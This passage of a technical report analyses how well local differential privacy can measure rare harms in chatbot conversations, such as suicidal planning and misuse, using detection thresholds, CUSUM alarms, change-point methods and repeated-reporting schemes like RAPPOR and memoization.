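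A developer that replaces its chatbot but keeps using the old error rates risks the same reversal, concluding that the new model reduced a harm it actually increased. Before comparing the two models, the developer needs newly labelled conversations from the new one. Under LDP, those conversations would have to come from users who agree to share their text, as the participants in *Beyond Simulations* did. Volunteers may write about different things from other users, in which case the error rates measured on their conversations will be wrong for everyone else.

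A corrected estimate also cannot reveal harm that the classifier never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked a company's automated agents for faults caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to scale up.

### AlignDP hides the events a harm monitor needs

*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies LDP directly to language-model telemetry. It aims to stop outsiders from using a model's logs to copy or retrain it. It randomizes common values with a version of RAPPOR, the system Google built for its Chrome browser, and the collector estimates their frequencies as usual. Rare values are more likely to identify someone, so the collector publishes only a bound instead of their frequencies.

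A frequency of 1% separates rare categories from common ones. Gaikwad tested the design on simulated data from 1,000 users with 20 categories, about four of them rare. The design recovered the common categories with moderate errors and kept the rare ones hidden, as intended.

This hides almost everything a harm monitor is meant to detect. OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT together come to at most 0.37% of weekly users. Suicidal planning could become six times as common and still be below the threshold.

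The privacy of the rare values is also doubtful. Gaikwad claims that they get "effective zero-ε" local privacy, which would mean that a report reveals nothing. But the described mechanism outputs a rare value as it is, without randomizing it. A collector who receives the label "suicidal planning" then knows that this user has it, and no finite ε satisfies the definition of LDP. The claim rests on a different kind of statement, a bound on the probability of telling one rare event from another in a sample of *n* users:

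$$\delta = e^{-2n(\alpha-\mu)^2},$$

where α is the 1% threshold and μ is the event's true frequency. This bound describes how far a frequency in a sample is likely to stray from the true one. It says nothing about what a single report reveals about its sender. It is also weak on its own terms. In the simulation each rare category had a frequency of 0.25%, and with 1,000 users the bound comes to 0.89, which hardly rules anything out.

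The budget for common values also needs checking, because it depends on how the device encodes its category. The simulation flips with probability 0.25, for which Gaikwad's formula correctly gives an ε of about 1.1 for a single bit. But if the device encodes its category as a row of bits with a single 1, any two categories differ in two bits, and Wang and colleagues calculate an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, for the same flip probability.

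Gaikwad acknowledges that a fixed threshold is a limitation and that a usable system would have to separate sensitive values from merely uncommon ones. For harm monitoring, the developer can do this in advance by fixing a list of harms and putting every label, however rare, through the same randomizer. Each user then gets the full LDP guarantee, and the collector gets an unbiased estimate for every harm on the list, although the noise may be many times larger than the count for the rarest ones.

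## Calculating the rarest harm and the smallest rise that can be detected

With a million users and ε = 1, a corrected count has a standard error of about 960 users, whether the harm affects ten people or ten thousand. An estimate of 1,200 affected users could easily occur in a week when nobody was affected. A developer planning to monitor a harm therefore needs to know how common it must be before the count can distinguish it from noise.

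### The detection threshold

The developer can set a threshold and treat any estimate above it as a sign that the harm is present. This produces a false alarm if the estimate is above the threshold when nobody has the label, and a miss if it is below the threshold when many people do.

With this many reports the noise follows a bell curve, which exceeds 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time. A line at 1.645 standard errors therefore produces 5% false alarms. To keep misses at 5% as well, the true count has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above the line. The detection threshold is the sum of the two, 3.29 standard errors:

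$$T_{\min} = 3.29\,\sqrt{n}\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For 100 million users at ε = 1, the standard error is about 9,600 users, the line is at 15,800 and the threshold is 31,600, or 0.032% of users. If a harm affected exactly 15,800 users, the estimate would cross the line only half the time.

The table gives the threshold as a share of all users, when each user sends one yes-or-no report.

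| ε | 1 million users | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.65% | 0.21% | 0.065% | 0.021% |
| 1 | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.032% | 0.010% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.044% | 0.014% | 0.0044% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0.014% | 0.0045% | 0.0014% |

Having a hundred times as many users lowers the smallest detectable share only tenfold. When ε is small, halving it doubles this threshold, so the developer needs four times as many users to compensate. Raising ε from 2 to 4 cuts the threshold by a factor of three, but a single "yes" then multiplies the odds that the sender's true answer is "yes" by 55 instead of seven.

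These thresholds apply to the classifier's labels, so the developer still has to subtract the expected false flags. A false-flag rate measured on 100,000 hand-checked conversations has a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. With a billion users, that is three times the standard error from randomization, so checking more conversations would reduce the total error more than increasing ε would.

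### What a trusted counter could detect

Under central differential privacy, someone counts the true labels and adds noise once. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by one or two users, and the same 5% error rates give a threshold of about five users, whether the count covers a million people or a billion. For 100 million users, the local threshold is more than 6,000 times higher.

*Local Differential Privacy* (2019), a tutorial, compares central and local error using a count of people who have HIV. The central error is on the order of 1/ε regardless of the number of participants *n*, while the local error is at least on the order of √*n*/ε.

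In practice, a central count of a common harm would vary by more than two users from week to week. If each of 100 million users independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, chance alone makes the true count vary by about 316. The variation that local noise adds, 9,600, is still 30 times as large.

### Why a better local method would not help

The √*n* looks like a weakness of Warner's spinner, which a cleverer randomizer might avoid. Several proofs rule this out.

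Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011), in *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, consider a collector trying to tell a population in which nobody has a trait from one in which a few randomly chosen people do. Suppose each user in the second population has the trait with a small probability π. Let *P*₀ be the probability that a user without the trait sends a certain report, and *P*₁ the probability that a user with it does. The report is then more likely in the second population than in the first by a factor of

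$$\frac{(1-\pi)P_0 + \pi P_1}{P_0} = 1 + \pi\left(\frac{P_1}{P_0} - 1\right).$$

LDP requires *P*₁/*P*₀ to be at most *e*^ε. At ε = 1 and π = 1/10,000, no method can produce a report that is more than 0.017% more likely in the second population than in the first. Each report is therefore extremely weak evidence, so the collector must combine a great many of them.

The definition also limits how fast the evidence adds up. For a small π, the squared ratio of signal to noise in *n* independent reports is at most

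$$n\pi^2\,\frac{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

To keep false alarms and misses at 5% each, the unsquared ratio must be at least 3.29. Solving for *n*π, the expected number of affected users, gives the same formula as the detection threshold above. Randomized response therefore reaches the limit when every user sends one report.

*Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2012) proved that if users communicate only with an untrusted server, the error in a yes-or-no count is on the order of √*n*, however many rounds or messages they exchange. Beimel and colleagues had earlier proved that the error is at least about √*n* divided by the number of rounds, which left open whether many rounds would reduce it.

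Those two results concern the count among the actual users. Statisticians usually want to estimate a rate in a wider population from which the users are a sample, and *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves that Warner's method is optimal for this purpose too. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013), by the same researchers, shows that for ε below 1, *n* private reports provide at most as much information as about ε²*n* ordinary observations. At ε = 0.1, 100 million private reports are equivalent to at most about a million ordinary observations.

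For rare harms, the loss is far greater than this upper limit suggests, because a direct count of a rare harm has very little random error. If ε = 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, then 100 million noisy reports estimate that rate about as precisely as truthful answers from a random sample of 108,000 people. For a trait that half the population shares, the same number of reports is about as precise as 21 million truthful answers.

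*Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) also shows that the loss can be worse than ε² for some averages, but not for a median. A developer that wants the average number of flagged messages per user may therefore need even more reports than one that asks a yes-or-no question.

*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) extends the comparison beyond simple counts. For the problems its method covers, if the central error must be at least α/ε, where α depends on the problem, then the local error must be at least roughly α√*n*/ε. All of these limits assume that users randomize independently and send the results straight to the collector. Designs that change this arrangement can come close to central accuracy without a trusted collector.

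### Which published harms are common enough

OpenAI published estimates of mental health risks among ChatGPT users in October 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, added estimates of other harms in January 2026. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. Severe reality distortion potential means that the model confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information. The study calls a distortion "actualized" when the conversation shows signs such as the user having acted on false beliefs or regretting following the model's advice.

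The table gives the number of reports needed at ε = 1 to detect each harm at all, and the number needed to detect a rise of one fifth within a week if the usual level is known.

| Harm | Published share | Reports to detect it | Reports to detect a rise of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.33% of conversations | 0.9 million | 22 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 4.4 million | 111 million |
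| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | 17 million | 431 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 20 million | 508 million |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% of conversations | 43 million | 1.1 billion |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% of conversations | 308 million | 7.7 billion |

For the shares of conversations, each user's device would report on one randomly chosen conversation, so that nobody spends the budget more than once.

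ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each user sent one report, the standard error at ε = 1 would be about 29,000 users. The estimate for possible psychosis or mania would be about 630,000 users, give or take 56,000, which is precise enough for planning a crisis response. The operator of a chatbot with five million users could detect only the two most common harms in the table, and could not tell within a week whether either had risen by a fifth.

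Detecting possible psychosis or mania takes about 20 million reports if the developer counts users and about a billion if it counts messages. OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.01%, is seven times smaller than its figure for users, and a share seven times smaller needs 49 times as many reports.

*Who's in Charge?* estimated the rate of actualized reality distortion at 0.048% from 1.5 million conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. With the same number of noisy reports at ε = 1, the interval would extend about 0.15 percentage points on each side of the estimate, so it would include both zero and four times the published rate. A developer would need almost three billion noisy reports to match the published interval.

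That interval covers only sampling error. The screening step kept almost 90% of conversations rated moderate or severe and missed the rest. The severity ratings usually fell within one level of a human's, but an error of one level is enough to confuse "moderate" with "severe". OpenAI warns that for harms this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

Developers also want to know whether a fix worked. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of undesirable responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it did not publish the rate for ordinary traffic. Suppose one in ten of the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning had been getting such a response. The update would then have reduced the affected share from 0.015% to about 0.005%, which is 88,000 fewer people among 900 million users. A comparison of the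 week before the update with the week after it includes noise from both weeks, so its standard error is about 41,000 people. The developer would need roughly three weeks of reports on each side to detect the improvement reliably. A developer with a tenth as many users would need more than five months on each side.

### Serious misuse is far below the threshold

The counts of serious misuse that developers publish are much smaller. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all the accounts Anthropic banned. Even if all 832 had been active in the same week on a service with 100 million users, they would have amounted to less than 3% of the threshold at ε = 1, and ten times as many would still have been too few to detect.

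A count would also not show what makes some of these accounts more dangerous than others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report patterns that challenge the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates the level of risk. A count contains even less information than those measures.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Trained staff review the automated flags in context before a referral. If 200 such people were all active in one week among 900 million users, the developer would have to raise ε to about 12.4 to bring the detection threshold down to 200. It would then receive about 3,700 false yeses along with the 200 true ones. A "yes" would raise the probability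 that its sender was one of the 200 from one in 4.5 million to about one in 20. The developer would know that the group existed, but it would again hold a list of suspects.

Child safety reports show how small the most urgent categories can be. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most came from matching uploads against known abuse images. Only 193, or about seven a week, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child.

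Counts of enforcement actions also don't measure prevalence. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). More misuse, better detection or a change in which rules it enforced could explain the increase. The total includes violations of any policy, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. OpenAI's referrals have a similar problem because, as Rijo points out, the company gave neither an earlier figure nor the number of users they came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing particular statistics.

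### An alarm that adds up weak evidence

A developer that tested each week separately at a 5% false-alarm rate would get two or three false alarms a year. To limit these to one in ten years, it could raise the alarm threshold to 2.89 standard errors, but it would then miss many real increases. For example, the last five weekly estimates might all be higher than usual without any of them crossing the threshold.

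A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses all of those weeks. The developer chooses a rise it wants to detect and keeps a running score. Each week it adds the new estimate to the score and subtracts the usual count plus half the chosen rise. If the score falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the score passes a limit.

Suppose 100 million users send a report every week, each with a fresh ε = 1 (if their privacy budgets allow it), and the label normally applies to 0.10% of them. The developer wants to catch a rise to 0.12%, from 100,000 users to 120,000, so it subtracts the midpoint, 110,000, from each estimate. A limit of about 21,500 gives one false alarm in ten years on average. In the example below, the rise happens at the start of week 4.

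| Week | True count | Noisy estimate | Estimate minus 110,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 97,000 | −13,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 112,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 104,000 | −6,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 126,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 120,000 | 113,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 6 | 120,000 | 124,000 | 14,000 | 33,000 (alarm) |

None of these estimates crosses the single-week line, which would be at about 128,000. The reset also matters because, without it, a long quiet period would push the score far below zero, and a real rise would first have to bring it back up to zero.

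The next table compares the average delays, with one false alarm in ten years for both methods and a CUSUM adjusted to each rise.

| Rise in the true share | Extra users | CUSUM | Each week tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to 0.12% | 20,000 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 0.10% to 0.11% | 10,000 | 9 weeks | 31 weeks |
| 0.10% to 0.105% | 5,000 | 25 weeks | 113 weeks |

An increase of 200 offenders would raise each weekly estimate by 0.02 standard errors. A CUSUM would go off after about seven and a half years on average, but it goes off about every ten years even when nothing has changed, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of an increase. To detect the increase with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the developer would have to average about 25,000 weeks of reports, or almost 480 years.

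A rise in the classifier's false-flag rate can also set off a CUSUM alarm, and holidays and school terms can change the true count. The developer should recalculate the usual level whenever the classifier changes, and investigate an alarm before concluding that the model has become more harmful. A year of reports is enough to estimate the usual level to within about 1,300 users, if nothing else changed during that year.

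### Finding the week when the rise began

After an alarm, the developer will want to know when the rise started so that it can check which model or feature it released then. *Who's in Charge?* shows that the cause of a rise can be hard to identify even without noisy reports. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common, particularly after May 2025. The timing matched the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the kinds of people who give feedback might also have changed, and the study does not settle on a cause.

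Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018) provides methods under ordinary differential privacy for raising an alarm as data arrive and for locating the change afterwards. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) covers alarms under LDP, which needs no trusted party. It addresses changes in how an outcome depends on several features at once, which are harder to detect than a rise in one rate. For example, long conversations could become riskier while short ones became safer, leaving the total unchanged. The paper also analyzes how much privacy delays detection and reduces accuracy.

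In *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026) study how to locate a single change after all the reports have arrived. They prove that the accuracy depends on the Chernoff information between the distributions of the data before and after the change, which measures how quickly the two become easier to tell apart with more observations. If the Chernoff information is *C*, the probability of confusing the two distributions after *m* observations falls roughly as *e*^(−*mC*).

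For the example rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, *C* is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ for true labels and 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for noisy ones at ε = 1, so each noisy report carries about 1/840 as much information about the change. The uncertainty about when the change happened is on the order of 1/*C* reports, which is 220,000 for true labels and 184 million for noisy ones. At 100 million reports a week, these take about 22 minutes and almost two weeks to collect, respectively. If the developer released two models a few days apart, it could not tell from the noisy reports which release coincided with the rise.

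Yadav and colleagues also work out which randomizers preserve the most Chernoff information. Randomized response does so when ε is large. When ε is small, each device should send only one noisy bit indicating whether its label is among those that the change makes more common. For yes-or-no labels, both methods are equivalent to Warner's spinner. With nine categories, the one-bit report can be better, but the developer has to know in advance which categories would grow. The analysis assumes a single lasting change and independent observations, so a harm that rises for a week after a viral post and then fades would need a different model.

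### Watching many harms and small groups

Suppose the developer uses optimized unary encoding to track 32 kinds of harm instead of one, among the same 100 million users at ε = 1. The standard error for each harm doubles to about 19,000, and the average delay in catching a rise of 20,000 users grows from three weeks to nine. Each of the 32 counts can also produce false alarms. To keep the whole system to one false alarm in ten years, the developer must limit each count to one in 320 years, which raises the delay to about 15 weeks.

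The cost is greater if users can show several harms at once and the developer wants to count all of them. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, prove that when a method estimates the average of *d* separate quantities per user, the total squared error scales as

$$\frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\min\{\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2\}}.$$

The total covers *d* quantities, so the squared error for each one grows in proportion to *d*, as it does when each device answers one question chosen at random. The result holds however the collector interacts with users, so a more elaborate exchange would not prevent this growth in error.

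Splitting the results by country, language or age group leaves fewer people in each count. In a country with a million users, the detection threshold at ε = 1 for a single yes-or-no question is 0.32%, ten times the threshold for 100 million users. A CUSUM there would take about a year and a half to detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and an average of about nine weeks to detect a doubling to 0.20%. Breaking 32 harms down by 50 countries would create 1,600 counts, and if each had one false alarm every ten years, the safety team would have about three to investigate every week.

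Monitoring a smaller group can make harm easier to detect if the harm is concentrated in that group. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The share was less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Including the software conversations would therefore add a lot of noise to the count but few cases.

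Suppose a harm affects 20,000 of 100 million users, all of them among the 10 million who use a separate companion app. With reports from all users, the threshold at ε = 1 is 31,600, and the developer would miss this harm about a third of the time. If only the companion app sends reports, the threshold falls to about 10,000 and the developer would almost certainly detect the harm.

This works because the developer already knows who uses the app. It would not work for a topic inside a general chatbot. If devices reported only after a conversation about relationships, each report would reveal that its sender had had such a conversation, even with noise added to the answer.

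## Reporting again and again without using up the privacy budget

The alarms in the previous section need a new estimate every week. If each weekly report used fresh noise at ε = 1, the collector could average a user's reports to reduce the noise, and the user's privacy loss would add up to ε = 52 over a year. *LDP-IDS* cites an analysis of Apple's use of LDP, which found that the accumulated loss soon became too large for meaningful protection.

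*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every new report reveals at least some fixed amount α, the reports together exceed any total privacy budget ε after ε/α rounds, whatever randomizer is used.

The example in this section has 100 million users, each with a yes-or-no label every week. Everything a user sends over 52 weeks must stay within a total ε of 1. The label normally applies to 0.10% of users, but after a role-play prompt spreads online, it applies to 0.30% for two weeks and then falls back.

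### Dividing the users instead of the budget

One way to stay within the year's total of ε = 1 is to use 1/52 of it each week. Alternatively, each device can pick one week at random, send a single report that week at the full ε = 1, and send nothing for the rest of the year. About 1.9 million devices then report each week.

The second design is much more accurate. When ε is small, the standard error of an estimated share is about 1/(ε√*n*). Dividing ε by 52 makes the error 52 times as large, but dividing the number of users by 52 makes it only about seven (√52) times as large. *LDP-IDS* calls the two designs budget division and population division, and proves that population division has the smaller error with either generalized randomized response or optimized unary encoding.

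The table's last column shows the chance that an alarm goes off in any one week of the burst, if the alarm tests each week separately and gives one false alarm in ten years.

| Design | Total ε for the year | Weekly detection threshold | Threshold for the year's average | Chance of an alarm in a burst week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at ε = 1 every week | 52 | 0.032% | 0.004% | almost 100% |
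| Budget split over 52 weeks | 1 | 1.7% | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| One random week per user | 1 | 0.23% | 0.032% | 50% |

If each user's device reports in one randomly chosen week, a single week of reports is not enough to detect a share as small as 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal planning, but three weeks of reports combined are. The design works however a user's label changes over time, but the device must choose its week in advance, without regard to what the user does. It must also send a report even if the user had no conversations that week, because a missing report would reveal their absence. *LDP-IDS* notes that users who join or leave partway through complicate the method.

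To continue after the first year, each device can keep the same slot and report every 52 weeks. Any 52 consecutive weeks then contain one report, so the guarantee becomes w-event privacy with *w* = 52. A user who stays for ten years still uses a total privacy budget of 10.

Personal windows, as in the scheme by Du and colleagues, would help a little. Suppose half the users accept a 26-week window and so report twice a year. If the developer weights the two halves equally, so that the frequent reporters do not dominate the estimate, the weekly threshold falls from 0.23% to about 0.20%.

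Tracking several harms raises the threshold again. If users can show any of eight harms and each device answers one randomly chosen question in one randomly chosen week, the threshold is 0.64% for each harm. Dividing the privacy budget among all 416 combinations of harm and week would raise it to almost 14%.

### Storing a noisy answer and reusing it

In memoization, a device stores a noisy answer and reuses it, so the collector cannot remove that noise by averaging repeated reports. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Google's system for Chrome does this in two steps. The first time a value occurs, the device randomizes it and stores the result, called the permanent randomized response. Each time it reports that value, the device adds fresh noise to the stored answer to produce the instantaneous randomized response. The fresh noise prevents a long stored answer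 from serving as an identifier for tracking the device. A collector with unlimited reports can eventually remove the fresh noise, but it then learns only the stored answer, which may be false.

Chrome used the system to learn which homepages people had, because malicious software often changes the homepage without the user's consent. About 14 million browsers reported daily, and the analysis could recognize a homepage if more than about 0.1% of them used it. A homepage suits memoization because it seldom changes. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the long-term guarantee weakens when a value changes often and its successive values are related. Someone who uses several devices also gets a separate stored answer on each, and the collector can average those answers.

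In the weekly example, a device needs one stored answer for "no" and another for "yes". The collector may eventually see both, so each can have an ε of 0.5. Without the second layer of noise, all 100 million devices can report every week with a detection threshold of 0.065%, less than a third of the threshold when each user reports in one random week.

Part of this gain is misleading because the stored noise hardly changes from week to week. An estimate that is 20,000 users too high in January is still about 20,000 too high in June, and averaging the monthly estimates does not correct the error.

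The more serious problem is that a device's stored answer for a harmless week may differ from its stored answer for a week with a flagged conversation. Suppose a device has stored "yes" for harmless weeks and "no" for flagged ones. If it sends "yes" for months, then "no" for two weeks, then "yes" again, the collector knows for certain that the true answer changed for those two weeks.

*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) calls this leak limited because the collector learns that a value changed but not what it was before or after. That is a reasonable defence for app usage, but it fails for a rare harm. Almost everyone's usual label is "no", so the two unusual weeks are almost certainly the weeks with flagged conversations, whichever answer the device sent.

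At ε = 0.5, the two stored answers differ on 53% of devices, so the burst would expose more than half of the people it affected. A smaller ε would hardly help, since even two fair coin flips differ half the time. The same leak makes the burst very easy to detect, because the collector can see individual people's answers change. Other users' stored noise is the same before and during the burst and cancels out when the two periods are compared, so the collector could estimate the number of extra users, 200,000, to within about 2,000.

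### Microsoft's rounding and output noise

Ding and colleagues adapted memoization to numbers that vary a little all the time, such as the seconds a person spends in an app. For a value *x* between 0 and a maximum *m*, the device sends a single bit, which is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} + \frac{x}{m}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At ε = 1, the probability of sending a 1 rises from 27% when *x* is 0 to 73% when *x* is *m*. The collector can estimate the average *x* from the share of 1s.

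If the device stored a separate bit for every possible number of seconds, it would use a different bit almost every day, and the collector could average those bits. Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately*, a blog post about the system, describes someone whose use of a program varies by 30 minutes on most days. The device therefore rounds the value first. Rounding every device's value the same way could bias the average badly, so each device picks its own random cutoff and keeps using it.

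Suppose the number is the minutes per day that someone spends with a companion chatbot, up to 240, and the device rounds it to either 0 or 240. Each device has its own cutoff for rounding up, which might be 140 minutes on one device and 40 on another. If a user's time varies between 50 and 70 minutes, neither device would change its answer, because the time never crosses either cutoff. Across all possible cutoffs, a user with 60 minutes has a 25% chance of being rounded up to 240, which gives the correct average of 60. Ding and colleagues prove that this rounding does not reduce accuracy, however coarse it is.

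The privacy guarantee applies among users who switch between the same number of rounded values on the same days. Among 3 million users over 31 days, more than 2 million kept the same rounded value throughout. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern of changes that at most one other user shared. People whose harmful conversations come in bursts are more likely to be in this minority than among the 2 million whose value never changed.

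The device flips each outgoing bit with a small probability γ to hide when a change happens. Microsoft's deployment in Windows 10 collected app usage every six hours with ε = 1 and γ = 0.2. Ding and colleagues state that a single round then satisfies ε = 0.686, but their formula gives 0.57. They also show that a device can report on any number of apps at once with a fixed extra privacy loss, because the usage times cannot add up to more than six hours. The same result would apply to the shares of a user's conversations that fall under different harms, if each conversation has only one label.

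In the weekly example, γ = 0.2 raises the detection threshold from 0.065% to 0.11%. The collector would still almost certainly notice the burst in its first week, because the 200,000 extra users are more than seven times the remaining weekly noise.

How well the flips protect a user depends on how long the problem lasts. Each week in which a device departs from its usual answer multiplies the odds of a real change by at most four. A two-week episode multiplies them by at most 16, so a user can still plausibly deny it when only 0.3% of users are affected. A ten-week episode can multiply them by about a million. Someone with flagged conversations all year is also safe, because their device uses the same stored answer throughout. The method therefore exposes people who have a problem that lasts for months and then ends, such as a long mental health crisis.

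### Hashing the categories

Memoization uses up even more of the budget when there are many categories. A device that can report nine categories has nine stored answers, and a user who passes through all of them uses up nine times the ε of one answer. Arcolezi and colleagues' method, LOLOHA, stores fewer answers. Each device picks a random hash function once and uses it to sort the categories into *g* buckets, where *g* can be as small as two. It stores one noisy answer for each bucket and adds fresh noise before every report. The privacy loss on the user's values is then at most *g* times the ε of one stored answer, however many categories there are.

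With nine categories and a total budget of ε = 1, two buckets allow ε = 0.5 for each stored answer, compared with 0.11 for nine separate answers. Before the fresh noise is added, the detection threshold for a rare category is about 0.13% with two buckets and 0.59% with optimized unary encoding and nine stored answers. In tests with simulated streams of 80 to 260 reports, the two-bucket version used about 15 to 25 times less budget than methods that store an answer for every value. The paper describes the savings as "orders of magnitude", but its formulas imply these factors. Hashing has no advantage for a yes-or-no label, which already has only two values.

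Hashing also hides some changes. With two buckets, a given harm shares a bucket with "no harm" on about half of all devices, and those devices send no sign that the harm has begun. On the other half, only the fresh noise conceals it. LOLOHA's guarantee does not cover the timing of changes, because its definition of privacy shuffles a user's values before measuring the loss. The hash function can also identify a device, because the device sends it to the server and never changes it.

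Arcolezi and colleagues measured how much timing reveals in Microsoft's method for histograms, which has no second layer of noise. When devices reported on every category, the server identified all the changes of nearly every user. When each device reported on one randomly chosen category, the server identified all the changes of fewer than 0.005% of users. That figure leaves out users for whom the server identified only some changes, even though one visible change is enough to reveal a person's only flagged week.

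### Reporting changes through a binary tree

*Amplification by Shuffling* takes another approach for labels that change at most *k* times per user over *d* time periods. Each week, the device encodes the change in the label as +1 if it switches from no to yes, −1 if it switches back and 0 otherwise. The label in any week is the sum of the changes up to that week.

Adding up 52 noisy weekly changes would also add up their noise, so the method arranges the weeks in a binary tree. Single weeks form the bottom level, pairs of weeks the next, then blocks of four, and so on. *Randomize the Future* (Ohrimenko, Wirth and Wu, 2021) gives an example with four periods, in which a user's labels are no, yes, yes, no, so the changes are 0, +1, 0, −1. The sum for the first two periods is +1 and the change in the third is 0, so the user's label in period 3 can be found by adding two numbers instead of three.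 For week 52, the method needs only three blocks of 32, 16 and 4 weeks.

Each device randomly chooses one of its *k* possible changes to report and ignores the others. It also randomly chooses one level of the tree. At the end of each block on that level, it sends +1 or −1. If the chosen change happened in that block, the device sends its true direction with probability *e*^(ε/2)/(1 + *e*^(ε/2)), or 62% at ε = 1. If it didn't, the device sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The server adds up the reports for the blocks it needs and scales the total to correct for the noise and for the changes and levels the devices left out. The whole sequence of reports satisfies ε-LDP, which also protects the timing of the changes. Memoization leaves that timing exposed.

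The largest error over all periods is on the order of (log *d*)²*k*√*n*/ε, so it grows very slowly with the number of periods, but the constants are large. In the weekly example, the detection threshold in week 52 is about 0.62% if labels change at most once and 1.2% if they change at most twice. Letting each user report in one random week gives a threshold of 0.23% without any limit on changes. For two changes, the tree becomes more accurate than this method only after about 6,000 periods, or more than 16 years of daily reports.

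Ohrimenko and colleagues reduced the cost of frequent changes. Their error is on the order of

$$\frac{\log d}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{k\,n\,\log(d/\beta)},$$

where β is the probability that an estimate misses by more than this. It grows with √*k* instead of *k* and is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. A device that gave each of *k* changes its own share of the budget would report each with an advantage over a coin flip on the order of ε/*k*. The new randomizer coordinates the noise across all *k* changes and gets an advantage on the order of ε/√*k*. It prepares this noise in advance, so it can respond each week without knowing what the user will do later. The weaker dependence on *k* saves a factor of four when *k* is 16, but only 1.4 when *k* is two.

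The limit on changes suits harm data poorly. Someone with flagged conversations in weeks 5, 9, 10 and 31 has three separate episodes, so their label changes six times. If the developer sets *k* to two, the device ignores everything after the first episode, and the count misses later episodes among the people who have the most. An odd limit such as *k* = 1 is worse, because the device can report the start of the first episode but never its end, so the estimate counts this user as affected for the rest of the year.

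The developer can choose a label that fits the limit, such as "has had at least one flagged conversation this year", which changes at most once. The estimate then measures how many people the harm has reached so far. It would miss a burst of harm that mostly affected people who had already had a flagged conversation.

### Updating only when something seems to have changed

If a harm stays at 0.10% for months, making a new estimate every week wastes privacy budget. In 2018, Joseph and colleagues proposed a method called THRESH. As Arcolezi and colleagues describe it, users' devices vote under LDP on whether the published estimate is still accurate enough, and the server collects a new one only if the votes suggest it isn't. The votes and the estimates share the privacy budget.

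THRESH assumes that the population changes only a few times. *Amplification by Shuffling* points out that THRESH also treats each user's data as a new, independent draw in every period. This assumption fits people in distress poorly, because their flagged weeks tend to follow one another.

Voting has a further weakness when the harm is rare, because each device has only its own user's label, and one flagged conversation cannot show whether the harm is spreading. If devices vote for an update whenever a conversation is flagged, the vote is itself a noisy count of the harm and has the same detection threshold as any other count with the same privacy budget.

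*LDP-IDS* has the server make the decision. One version of the method, population absorption, divides the users into two halves. In the weekly example, about 960,000 users from one half report each week to test whether the share has changed. The server compares their estimate *ĉ* with the last published figure *r* and calculates

$$dis = (\hat{c} - r)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\hat{c}).$$

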